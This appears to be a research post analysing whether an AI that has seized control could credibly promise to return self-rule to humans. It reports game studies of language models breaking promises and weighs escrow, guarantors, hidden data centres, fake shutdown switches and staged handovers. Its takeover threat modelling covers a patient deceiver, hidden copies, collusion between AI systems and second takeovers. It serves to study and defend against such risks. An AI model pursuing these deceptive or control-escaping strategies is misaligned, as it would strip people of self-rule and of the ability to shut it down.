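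Tang and colleagues describe a simple version of this problem in today's chatbots. A customer service bot may promise that a colleague will call back, even though it has no way to pass on the request. In theories of commitment, one agent cannot directly commit another, so the bot cannot commit its colleague to calling. A controlling AI that made promises on behalf of its successor would have the same problem unless it could determine what the successor would want.

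A controlling AI might be able to pass on its goals, including any wish to keep its word, since it would presumably design the next version itself and would have good reason to preserve them. But it would have to verify its successor's intentions, just as people would have to verify its own, and it might still get this wrong even with better tools than people have. People could ask to repeat the inspection after every upgrade, before the new version took charge. If the AI refused, they would have to trust a system that no human had examined.

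### How language models keep promises in games

An AI's behaviour is easier to observe than its internal activations, but AI systems can behave differently when they recognise a test. Smith and colleagues describe the concern that a system might seem helpful during tests and turn against people once in use. So far, researchers have studied promise-keeping by language models mostly in simple games.

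In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games. In one game, each player has five tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players divide it equally, so with three or more players, each does better by holding tokens back. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its real move in private.

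On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 percent for a small Qwen model to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke it an average of 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

The experiment's design probably raised these rates. The researchers told the models to maximise their own payout. They also assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too, but this experiment did not test that.

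For most of the models, the written reasoning usually did not mention that they were going back on an announcement. This is a problem for lie detection. If an AI makes a promise with no thought of breaking it, and later breaks it because another action benefits it more, a probe may find no lie when the promise is made.

*When Agents Lie*, a July 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, let three models make their own promises. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9 percent in one where somebody must volunteer to accept a lower payoff. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken promises ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 percent of its promises in the effort game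 and 96.7 percent in one about splitting a restaurant bill. In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the private plans. Reading such plans would be the easiest way to verify an AI's intentions, but Shi and colleagues caution that the plans may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

In these games, keeping a promise did not always help the other players, and breaking one sometimes did. In the restaurant game, the Llama models often announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. When Claude and GPT models played that game together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of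 5, although they were still ordering the expensive dish and were all worse off than if they had cooperated. A controlling AI could earn the same kind of trust by accurately announcing what it already planned to do.

Acting on announcements could also reduce a model's earnings. When four Claude models announced that they would order the cheap dish, a single Llama model playing with them tended to order it, and the Claude models then ordered the expensive one. The Llama model earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude models earned 2.62.

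### Why game results do not predict a ruling AI

Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates to estimate how often AI systems in real use deceive people. Both studies also differ from the case of a controlling AI. The researchers told the models to seek the best outcome for themselves, the stakes were imaginary, and all the players had equal power, whereas an AI that had taken over the world would have goals of its own and no equals. The rates in these games therefore do not show whether a controlling AI would keep its word.

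The variation within each model is more informative. If the same model can be perfectly honest in one game and break most of its promises in another, its record in one situation is weak evidence of how it will behave in the next. A promise of self-rule depends on how the AI behaves in year five, when it has the most to lose by keeping its word and people are least able to punish a breach, and it will have no record in that situation.

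People could try to test the AI's intentions by staging a situation in which it wrongly believed that resistance had become hopeless. Researchers can do something like this with a chatbot that knows its situation only from the text they give it. But if a controlling AI ran the communications networks, people could hardly convince it that they had lost their weapons.

### Promises that an AI lacks the means to keep

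Whether an AI could carry out a promise does not depend on its intentions. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues examined chatbots that promise things such as a reminder tomorrow morning when they have no way to act until the user writes again. People can establish that such a promise is empty from the start by looking at how the chatbot is set up.

In one test, models received 293 requests of this kind. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about what they could do later, made an empty promise in 37.2 percent of their replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7 percent, for a total failure rate of 45.9 percent. Telling them about their limits cut that rate to 25.0 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging its own replies, had a failure rate of 4.4 percent. Its rate was low mostly because it told users that it could not do what they asked.

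Even when the small models could use a scheduling tool, they sometimes promised a reminder and never set one. This happened with 7.6 percent of the promises that needed the tool, excluding replies in which the model still needed a time from the user.

People could ask the same questions about a promise to restore self-rule. In the invented example, the third stage is the return of infrastructure. If nobody is learning to run the power grid, and the control systems accept commands only from the AI, then nothing has been done to make that return possible, even if the AI is sincere. People could check much of this themselves by visiting training centres and trying out the controls. Bad answers would be strong evidence that the promise will fail, while good ones would show only that the AI could keep it if it still wanted to.

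### Why a patient deceiver would keep small promises

A controlling AI would probably build a record of kept promises whether or not it was honest. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, in which a player can do better by cooperating for nine rounds and cheating only in the tenth. Someone who watched only the first nine rounds couldn't tell this player from an honest one, because both would have the same perfect record.

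In the invented figures, waiting five years and then breaking the promise is worth 15 more to the AI than a binding return of power. It could therefore give up almost 15 to keep smaller promises and still gain from the deception. If reopening local councils and repairing hospitals reduced that advantage by 5, also an invented number, the AI would still be 10 ahead.

A record of kept promises is some evidence that an AI is not a careless or impatient deceiver, since that kind might give itself away early. Current models can be impatient. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round and only 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results. But a controlling AI that had hidden its aims until it was strong enough to take over, as in Shulman's account, would already have shown that it could wait. A kept promise deserves the most weight when such an AI could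 have broken it safely and profitably at the time.

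## Devices that could bind a controlling AI

If neither an AI's record nor a probe can show what it will do in year five, people can try to change what it will be able to do by then, or what it will lose by breaking its promise. Such a device would be useful only if people could verify independently of the AI that it worked. The relevant research covers crises between states, civil wars and treaties on AI development, so applying it to an AI that already rules extends it beyond its original subject.

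### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to make a promise costly to fake, called sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically from the anger of voters. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon notes that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

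Sinking costs works badly in the invented example. Suppose people will wait only if the AI first destroys some of its own factories. An AI that plans to break its promise gains 25 if people wait, because it gets 85 instead of the 60 it would expect from an immediate revolt. A selfish AI that is willing to be bound gains only 10 (70 instead of 60). Any sacrifice large enough to deter the liar would therefore also deter the AI that people want to deal with. An AI that valued keeping its word at 20 would gain 30, so a sacrifice worth between 25 and 30 would distinguish it from the liar, but people could hardly measure the AI's values that precisely.

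A penalty that applies only if the AI breaks its promise does not hurt an honest AI, so people should generally prefer arrangements that bind the AI over impressive sacrifices it makes in advance. The penalty must outweigh what the AI would gain by breaking the promise, which is 15 in year five. Such a penalty is hard to find because a controlling AI has no voters to punish it.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes more drastic ways of binding oneself, which rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One of his examples is the time lock on a bank vault. A manager who cannot open the vault before morning has no reason to give in to a robber at night. Schelling adds that such a sacrifice needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it.

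### Assets in escrow

Schelling also imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller now knows that the buyer would lose by agreeing to a higher price. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off becomes too expensive.

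A controlling AI could similarly place assets in escrow with somebody else, which it would lose if it broke its promise. Money would be a poor choice for an AI that ran the economy. Computer chips it valued highly, or the only keys to encrypted data it needed, would be better. If the AI had an even chance of getting the assets back after breaking its promise, they would have to be worth more than 30 to deter it in year five, twice as much as if the loss were certain.

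The AI could seize the assets, or threaten or persuade their holders. Spreading the assets among many holders would help, but the rules for releasing or destroying them would matter just as much. If every holder had to agree before the AI lost anything, it would need to win over only one. If any holder could act alone, one angry person could destroy the assets while the AI was keeping its word, so an honest AI might refuse those terms. Requiring a majority would reduce both risks.

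### An outside guarantor

Civil wars offer the best evidence on guarantors. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) argues that civil wars rarely end in a negotiated peace because peace requires the two sides to disband their separate armies and live in one state. Whoever disarms can no longer enforce the agreement or survive an attack. Disarming gradually does not remove the danger, because each side knows that the other can wait for it to become defenceless and then attack.

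Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. All six in which an outside power guaranteed the parties' safety ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, compared with only two of the 35 without a guarantee. This comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, since in most of the 35 the sides never negotiated. Among the 17 wars with formal negotiations, settlements succeeded in all six with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. The difference is still large, although outside powers may have chosen to guarantee agreements that already looked promising.

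An outside guarantor's promise also has to be credible. Walter says the guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show its resolve, such as stationing troops where fighting would begin. The guarantor also has to stay in place. When peacekeeping forces withdrew after the settlements in Laos and Vietnam, fighting soon resumed.

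A controlling AI and the people it rules are in much the same position as enemies in a civil war. They share the same territory, and a full return of power would leave the AI exposed to people who might want to destroy it. A guarantor could reassure both sides, which few other devices would do. But Walter's guarantors were at least as strong as the warring parties, and a controlling AI can by definition overrule human governments. A country that had escaped the AI's control might report breaches or shelter people, but it could not enforce the promise unless it could defeat the AI.

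### Other AI systems as guarantors

Another AI system might be strong enough to bind a controlling AI, and it might also make more reliable commitments than a human government. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post edited in July 2026, describes how two AI systems might bargain by each adopting a program that sets out its demands and what it will do if they disagree. Each program can depend on the other side's program. For example, an AI could commit to accepting half of a disputed resource but fighting if offered less. The two could check each other's commitments through a server they both trusted, or with tools for reading each other's internal workings.

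A guarantor AI could use these methods to commit to fighting the controlling AI if that AI broke its promise to people. But the same methods would let the two systems make a binding agreement against people's interests. In the invented example, permanent control is worth 30 more to the controlling AI than an agreed return of power, so it could offer the guarantor anything up to 30 not to fight. Schelling's third party could be bought off too, but here people might be unable to read the deal or even know that it existed. The post models bargaining between two AI agents whose commitments are fully credible, and people take no part in that bargaining.

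A guarantor would be harder to win over if it valued human self-rule for its own sake, or if it feared that the controlling AI would turn on it next. But people would have to verify those motives with the same inadequate tools they have for verifying the controlling AI's. Using several guarantors would make collusion harder, provided they were different enough from one another. Systems built from the same underlying model might fail together, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) recommends diversifying models to reduce that risk.

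A guarantor strong enough to defeat the controlling AI could also take its place. People would then need a reason to believe that the guarantor would give up power, just as they did with the controlling AI. They would be better off with two AI systems of similar strength, neither able to rule without human support, than with a single powerful protector.

### Power supplies, chips and weapons

Giving humans control of power stations, chips and weapons would directly improve their odds in a fight. This could keep their chance of successful resistance above 30 percent, the threshold at which the AI in the example has reason to keep its word.

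The parties to Zimbabwe's war of independence cared a great deal about who controlled the army. Walter quotes the rebel leader Robert Mugabe, who said in 1977 that he would rather let Ian Smith, the head of the white minority government, have every seat in parliament while the rebels controlled the army than the other way round. Mugabe said a parliament without an army was "not transference of power at all". People offered a legislature by a controlling AI should view the offer the same way.

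Humans would need practical control, not just formal possession. Soldiers would need weapons that worked without software or communications supplied by the AI, and engineers would need to be able to disconnect a data centre without cutting off a hospital. People could test both, which makes this device easier to check than most, but the AI could have left a hidden way to disable the equipment when it was needed.

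An AI might refuse to be bound even if it meant to keep its promise, because humans could use their new power over it to demand more. Finland refused to cede islands to Stalin for the same reason. In their survey of formal models, *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more. The models suggest that a series of short-term deals may avoid war if power grows gradually with resources. An AI could more easily hand over many small power stations gradually than a single switch that could kill it.

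### Deleted copies and automatic handovers

Software can be copied, so an AI that people shut down in one place may still be running in another. If the AI deleted its spare copies, it would lose this protection and depend on people's goodwill. An AI that was lying about restoring self-rule would therefore have a lot to lose by really deleting them all. But people who watched it delete a hundred copies still couldn't tell whether any others remained.

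Software could also carry out the handover automatically, for example by transferring control of the grid to human operators on a fixed date. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents could serve as commitment devices because they can act on complicated conditions that are hard to write into a contract. The program's value would depend mostly on who controlled the machine running it, since an AI with that control could alter the program, stop its clock or switch off the power.

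Any conditions in the program are another weakness, because the AI might supply the figures used to judge whether people have met them. A fixed date is harder to manipulate. Either way, software can transfer only passwords and permissions, not the skill to run a power grid. The best version would use hardware that people had built and guarded themselves, and that was simple enough for engineers to inspect in full.

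| Device | What a liar would lose | Who could check it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in escrow | The assets, if it could not recover them | The people holding them | The AI, by force or by winning over the holders |
| Human guarantor | Little, unless the guarantor could defeat it | Anyone able to observe the guarantor's forces | The AI by defeating the guarantor, or the guarantor by leaving |
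| AI guarantor | Its control, if the guarantor acted | People, only if they could verify the guarantor's motives | The two AI systems, by a secret deal |
| Transfer of power supplies, chips and weapons | Part of its ability to win a fight | Engineers and soldiers who tried out the equipment | The AI, by force, sabotage or hidden access |
| Deletion of copies | Its insurance against shutdown | Nobody completely | The AI, from any copy it had kept |
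| Automatic handover | The option of delaying | Engineers who could inspect the code and the machine | Whoever controlled the machine or its data |

Transferring physical means seems the most promising of the six devices, because people could test it and it does not depend on a third party staying loyal. It could also make escrow more secure by giving the holders a way to defend what they held. But it would be much less useful if the AI had kept secret copies or reserves.

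### Proving that nothing is hidden

An agreement between governments to limit AI development would face a similar problem, since one government could hide computers from the others. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task of checking compliance into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to become impossible as violations require less computing power.

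They measure a facility's size in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A facility of 10,000 units draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 units, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 units, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive features outside. One automated classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that threshold.

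Electricity records have similar limits. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A mid-sized commercial customer uses about 100 kilowatts, and there are millions of those customers.

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 units cannot be ruled out, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They report that the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the total, though it had looked only for large facilities.

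A single copy needs far less than that. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, said that the most capable systems need at least 8 to 16 chips to run, or 72 or more if their design divides the work among specialised parts. At 8 to 16 chips each, 6 to 12 copies could run at once in a container with 100 chips. A copy that was stored but not running would need some storage drives and almost no electricity. Future systems may need more or fewer chips, but people should assume that they cannot prove every copy is gone.

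People might still be able to limit what a hidden copy could do. A few copies in a container have no robots, factories or armies, and would have to regain control of those through hacking or persuasion. A hidden site with 100,000 chips and its own power supply would be much more dangerous. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares possible locations for such a site. Underwater sites are technically possible but very hard to maintain, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. Mines and excavated caverns are easier to maintain, and ordinary industrial buildings are even easier to set up. These comparisons assume human builders who might be noticed. An AI with capable robots would have less trouble with repairs, and if it also ran the construction industry, it could make the work look routine.

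New chips are easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, that only three companies make the memory these chips require, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They do not think anyone could build a secret plant for frontier chips today. If people took over these companies' factories early, they could stop a hidden reserve of chips from growing. After several years of AI rule, they would also have to ask whether the AI had built factories of its own.

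A thorough search could still expose a careless liar. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding any hidden site, independently of the others. If the AI has ten sites, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one and so learn that it lied, but they have only a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. If it has one site, they will miss it one time in ten. A careful liar would therefore keep very few hidden sites, and a search that found nothing would be better evidence against a large hidden force than against a small one.

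### Inspectors that the AI does not control

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways for governments to check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached from outside could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three methods, whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying, rely on people. Baker and colleagues think all six together could eventually give governments confidence, but governments could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems.

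The verification methods that are most ready for use today might be the first to fail under a controlling AI. A site run by robots has no staff to interview or to blow the whistle. Intelligence agencies would depend on satellites and communications that the AI might control. Chips that report on themselves would be of little use if the AI had designed them. Baker and colleagues already list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem between ordinary governments.

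External sensors look more useful, because people can add them to existing equipment. In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors stay on site continuously at declared data centres and measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest jointly monitored entrances, so that nobody can move chips in or out unnoticed, and cameras that inspectors install themselves. They judge that governments could have the monitored entrances working in less than two years.

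These proposals assume that the inspectors answer to someone other than the party they inspect. An independent government must be able to send them in, protect them, read their reports and act on what they find. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside how two powers would verify each other's enforcement, which would be harder if an AI ruled both. The camera's pictures would prove very little if they travelled over the AI's network to a computer the AI had built.

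People could do better with checks that need no complicated equipment. It is very hard to establish what a working chip is computing, but engineers with their own meters can confirm that a building draws no electricity, and guards can confirm that nobody has reconnected it. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubt. If a controlling AI agreed to switch off half of its known data centres under human guard, people could verify this with tools they already understand, though they would still have to trust that it had no undisclosed data centres.

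### Could it take control again?

An AI that has taken control once might be able to do it again and take back whatever it had handed over. This objection applies to every device in the table. If the AI first took control with no weapons of its own, starting from data centres that people owned and guarded, then giving people back their weapons and data centres would only restore the conditions in which it succeeded.

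But the AI's first takeover may have depended on advantages it could not get again, such as the surprise in Shulman's account or the willing human help in Christiano's. After a takeover, people would probably refuse to put AI systems in charge of factories and data centres again, and would watch for signs of a second attempt.

Walter's study gives this reply some support. The two civil wars that ended in a settlement without a guarantor, in Colombia and Yemen, were the only two in which neither side could launch a surprise attack. The warring parties had no organised armies of their own and relied on forces whose loyalty they could buy. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a promise needs less enforcement if nobody can break it suddenly.

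Making a surprise attack harder would also help an AI that meant to keep its word. Baliga and Sjöström explain that when striking first gives an advantage, even parties that prefer peace may attack out of fear that the other side is about to. People who thought the AI could retake the grid overnight would have reason to destroy its remaining servers first, and the AI would have reason to expect this.

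However, people would be weaker than they were before the takeover. They might have lost skills, factories and trusted institutions, while the AI would have learned exactly how they resisted. It might have left itself hidden access to the systems it returned. It might also find new human helpers, and a second takeover could need far fewer of them than the number of unsuspecting customers the first one needed. The reply is therefore most convincing if the AI gained power slowly and with people's consent, and least convincing if it outwitted people who were already on their guard. People who have to judge the promise should try to find out which happened.

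The devices would only have to make a second takeover risky enough that the AI prefers to keep its word. In the invented example, it prefers to do so if an attempt to retake control would succeed less than 70 percent of the time. That figure assumes that a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing. If hidden copies would let it survive a failure with an outcome worth 40, it would have reason to try whenever its chance of success was above 50 percent. Hidden copies are therefore dangerous even if they cannot retake control by themselves, because they reduce what the AI would lose by failing.

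### The same power serves threats

Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make credible commitments is dual-use, since whoever can make a believable promise can often make a believable threat. Ransomware criminals, for example, would make more money if they could prove they would unlock a victim's files after payment. Most of Schelling's examples are of people who bind themselves to get a better deal at someone else's expense.

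An automatic handover could easily become a threat. The AI might offer a program that would return control of the grid in year five, but would also cut off a city's electricity if people attacked a data centre before then. The threat would be more credible because it was automatic, and the AI could truthfully say it could no longer prevent the punishment. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system intended to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Once triggered, such a system leaves little chance to correct a mistake.

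Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may not be enough to bind a controlling AI. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead. People under a controlling AI might be even more inclined to defer to a system they had depended on for years.

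Before accepting any device, people should work out whose options it removes. A time lock that stops the AI from delaying the handover binds only the AI, whereas an automatic penalty for human disobedience binds people and could keep working after the AI had broken its side of the agreement. An AI worried about its survival might reasonably ask for protection, such as one data centre that people could inspect but not quickly destroy. This wouldn't let the AI punish anybody, but it would give it a base for a second takeover, so people would need to agree on a size limit for the site and keep their own meters on its power supply.

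## How to design and read a staged return of control

Even with some of these devices in place, a controlling AI would have to hand over power in some order, and people would have to decide after each step whether to keep waiting. Edelstein thought that returning control gradually, as the Allies did in Italy, was a promising way for an occupier to show that it means to leave. Most theory about building trust in steps concerns rival states or business partners, so applying it to an AI is again an extrapolation.

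### What stages add and what they hide

Each stage is a test the AI might fail, and people risk less at a time than if they relied on a single handover in year five. The forum post *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* illustrates the second advantage with two parties who want to fund a joint project but don't trust each other. Instead of paying a million dollars at once, each pays $10, then another $10, and so on. Whoever cheats early gains $10 but gives up a share of a far more valuable project.

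But small stages don't reduce what people lose by waiting. The two parties can stop after three payments and be only $30 poorer, whereas if people in the invented example stop waiting after three years, their chance of successful resistance will already have fallen from 40 to 25 percent, assuming it drops five points a year.

Stages can also mislead, because a deceiver (an AI that makes the promise while planning to keep power) will make any concession that is worth less to it than keeping people from revolting. Suppose that people would revolt if the AI refused a concession. A deceiver gains 25 if people wait until year five (85 instead of 60), so today it would give up anything worth less than that, and an early concession has to be larger to reveal anything. After four years, refusing would leave it with 80, so it would give up no more than 5. The same concession is therefore better evidence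 in year four than in year one, but by then people have only a 20 percent chance of winning if the AI refuses.

The AI gives up very little when it makes concessions it can later reverse. For example, it could reopen every local council in year one and dissolve them all in year five.

Starting small seems to improve behaviour along the way. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports online experiments in which one player repeatedly had to rely on another. The stakes either stayed equal or started small and grew at one of three speeds. Smaller starts gave the second player a stronger incentive to build a good reputation, and the first player earned more. However, someone who means to cheat at the end has this incentive too, so people might live better during a staged return without learning whether the AI would complete it.

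### How large a stage has to be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd finds in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that distrustful states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A staged return of control could meet this condition, because an honest AI was going to give up its powers anyway and so loses less by handing them over than a deceptive AI would.

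Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's model. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. A benign player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point for betraying a partner who cooperates. For a hostile player, these two scores are reversed. Players of either type lose a point if they cooperate and their partner betrays them, and get nothing if both betray. Each player knows only its own type. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign, and let α be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second-round stakes.

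Suppose that other benign players cooperate in the first round and other hostile ones don't. A hostile player that betrays at once can expect 2αt, and then nothing, because its partner will no longer cooperate. If it pretends to be benign and betrays in the second round, it can expect α(2t − 1) followed by 2t. Betraying at once is better for it if

α > 2t

A benign player will risk cooperating in the first round if t is at least one half, or if

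α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

With the observer's starting belief of 20 percent, benign players therefore cooperate and hostile ones don't if the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. Below that range, hostile players sometimes cooperate as a pretence, and above it, benign players are afraid to cooperate. Kydd's model implies that a suitable range exists however low trust is, although it narrows as trust falls.

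The AI in the invented example proposes to return local government first, which is surely worth far less than 40 percent as much as an independent means of shutting it down. People would learn little from that handover. Nobody could measure such stakes precisely, but control of a large share of the power stations would come closer to the range.

The first stage might have to be larger still, because this version of the model leaves out changes in power. A hostile party that is growing stronger has a further reason to cooperate in the meantime. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers struggled to interpret its cooperation with existing institutions because a China with hostile aims would have cooperated too.

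People might also fail to recognise an honest AI. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, so cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were larger. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at medium stakes. Across all levels of trust, when cooperating in the first round would have served benign players better, they betrayed their partner 43 percent of the time, apparently because many assumed the worst about their partner.

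Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced leaders might do better than these students. But the observer's trust, at 20 percent, is lower than any level in the experiment, and people who had just lost their governments might be even more inclined to assume the worst.

### What four stages should do to an observer's belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in light of evidence, and it is easiest to follow by counting cases. Suppose 1,000 AI systems all make the same promise. If we start with a 20 percent belief that such a system is honest, we count 200 as honest and 800 as deceivers. Suppose also that an honest AI has a 95 percent chance of carrying out each of the first three stages, since even an honest attempt can fail, and that a deceiver has a 90 percent chance. For the fourth stage, an independent means of shutdown, the chance is 90 percent for an honest AI and 5 percent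 for a deceiver.

| Stage completed (all figures illustrative) | Honest AIs still on schedule | Deceivers still on schedule | Share that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Local government | 190 | 720 | 21% |
| Legislature and courts | 181 | 648 | 22% |
| Infrastructure | 171 | 583 | 23% |
| Means of shutdown | 154 | 29 | 84% |

The formula does the same calculation with probabilities. After the first stage, the belief should be

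0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an honest AI is than a deceiver to behave as observed. An honest AI is only 1.06 times as likely as a deceiver to keep its promise at each of the first three stages, but 18 times as likely at the fourth. Three kept promises should therefore raise an observer's confidence that the AI is honest by less than three percentage points.

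Even that figure is slightly too high. The calculation treats each stage as a separate chance for a deceiver to fail, but one patient enough to complete one easy stage would probably complete them all. If the same 90 percent of deceivers and the same 95 percent of honest AIs completed all three, the belief would stay at 21 percent.

A missed stage is stronger evidence than a completed one. Of the 1,000 systems, 10 honest ones and 80 deceivers would miss the first stage, so a miss should sharply lower the probability that the AI is honest, to 11 percent. The AI may still be honest and have missed the stage because something went wrong.

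The jump to 84 percent depends heavily on assuming that only 5 percent of deceivers would give people a real way to shut them down. If 20 percent would, the belief should rise only to 57 percent. An AI with hidden copies might be willing to give people a real way to shut it down.

### If the means of shutdown might be fake

A deceiver could also offer a switch that doesn't work. Suppose every deceiver that withholds a real switch offers a fake one, an honest AI never offers a fake, and people always recognise a real switch. The result then depends on how often people mistake a fake for a real one.

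| Chance that a fake passes (all figures illustrative) | Belief that the AI is honest | Chance that the switch works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 50% | 34% | 40% |
| 100% | 21% | 25% |

If fakes always pass, being handed a switch should lower the observer's belief that the AI is honest from 23 to 21 percent, because every deceiver can appear to complete this stage and some honest AIs will not. Engineers who built the switch and ran their own wires to it might be near the second row of the table, while people who were given a button would be near the bottom.

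The right-hand column matters more than the middle one. In the top row, 16 percent of the AIs that complete the stage are still deceivers, but people can shut those down too. A real switch protects people from an AI that lied, or one that meant its promise in year one and changed its mind later. People should put more effort into testing the switch than into working out why the AI handed it over.

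### Putting the hard-to-reverse powers early

The order of the stages doesn't change the final 84 percent, but it affects when people find out whether the AI is honest. If the AI had to hand over the means of shutdown first, 180 honest AIs and 40 deceivers would do so, and the belief that the AI is honest would rise from 20 to 82 percent in the first year. If the AI refused, that belief would fall to about 3 percent while people still had close to a 40 percent chance of successful resistance. Under the AI's own schedule, they would learn this only when their chance had fallen to 15 percent.

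People should therefore ask first for powers that the AI would find hard to take back. For example, the AI could easily repeal a law giving people authority over the grid, but it would have much more difficulty retaking power stations that human crews run and guard without its software.

People could also make an early test more revealing by keeping up some pressure while the stages go well. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) presents a model in which a rising state has less reason to fake cooperation if a declining state maintains limited containment of it. In the invented example, suppose guards at the data centres kept the chance of successful resistance from falling below 25 percent. A deceiver could then expect 75 in year five instead of 85. It would give up no more than 15 in exchange for quiet in year one, so a smaller concession would be enough to expose it. An honest AI would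 face the same guards, and might see them as a sign that people did not intend to keep their side of the agreement.

Concessions that are hard to reverse don't always convince people. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which lapsed in 2019 after the United States withdrew, eliminated a whole class of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2019), it also broke new ground in verification, and most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. Yet shortly before the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's European Gamble* described Western fears that removing the missiles would erode the rest of NATO's nuclear deterrent, and added that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, evidently hoped it would. A concession can be real and still be part of a plan to weaken the other side, so people offered an early handover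 should ask what they would have to give up in return.

### Why an honest AI might fear early shutdown

An AI that meant to keep its promise could have good reasons to hand over the means of shutdown last. Yoder (2026) points out that the best-known ways for states to show peaceful intentions, such as cutting their armed forces, leave even a peaceful state more vulnerable to attack. Honest parties may therefore avoid strong signals, which makes it easier for dishonest parties to send weak ones without arousing suspicion. An AI that handed over a shutdown switch in the first year would be trusting people when they were angriest and had no courts or legislature to restrain whoever held it.

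A few people determined to use the switch, whatever the consequences, could be enough to make the AI attack out of fear, even if it didn't believe that most people wanted to destroy it. Baliga and Sjöström describe how such attacks can begin with a small chance of meeting an opponent who is certain to attack. The most nervous peaceful parties strike first, which gives slightly less nervous ones reason to do the same, and the fear can spread until everyone attacks.

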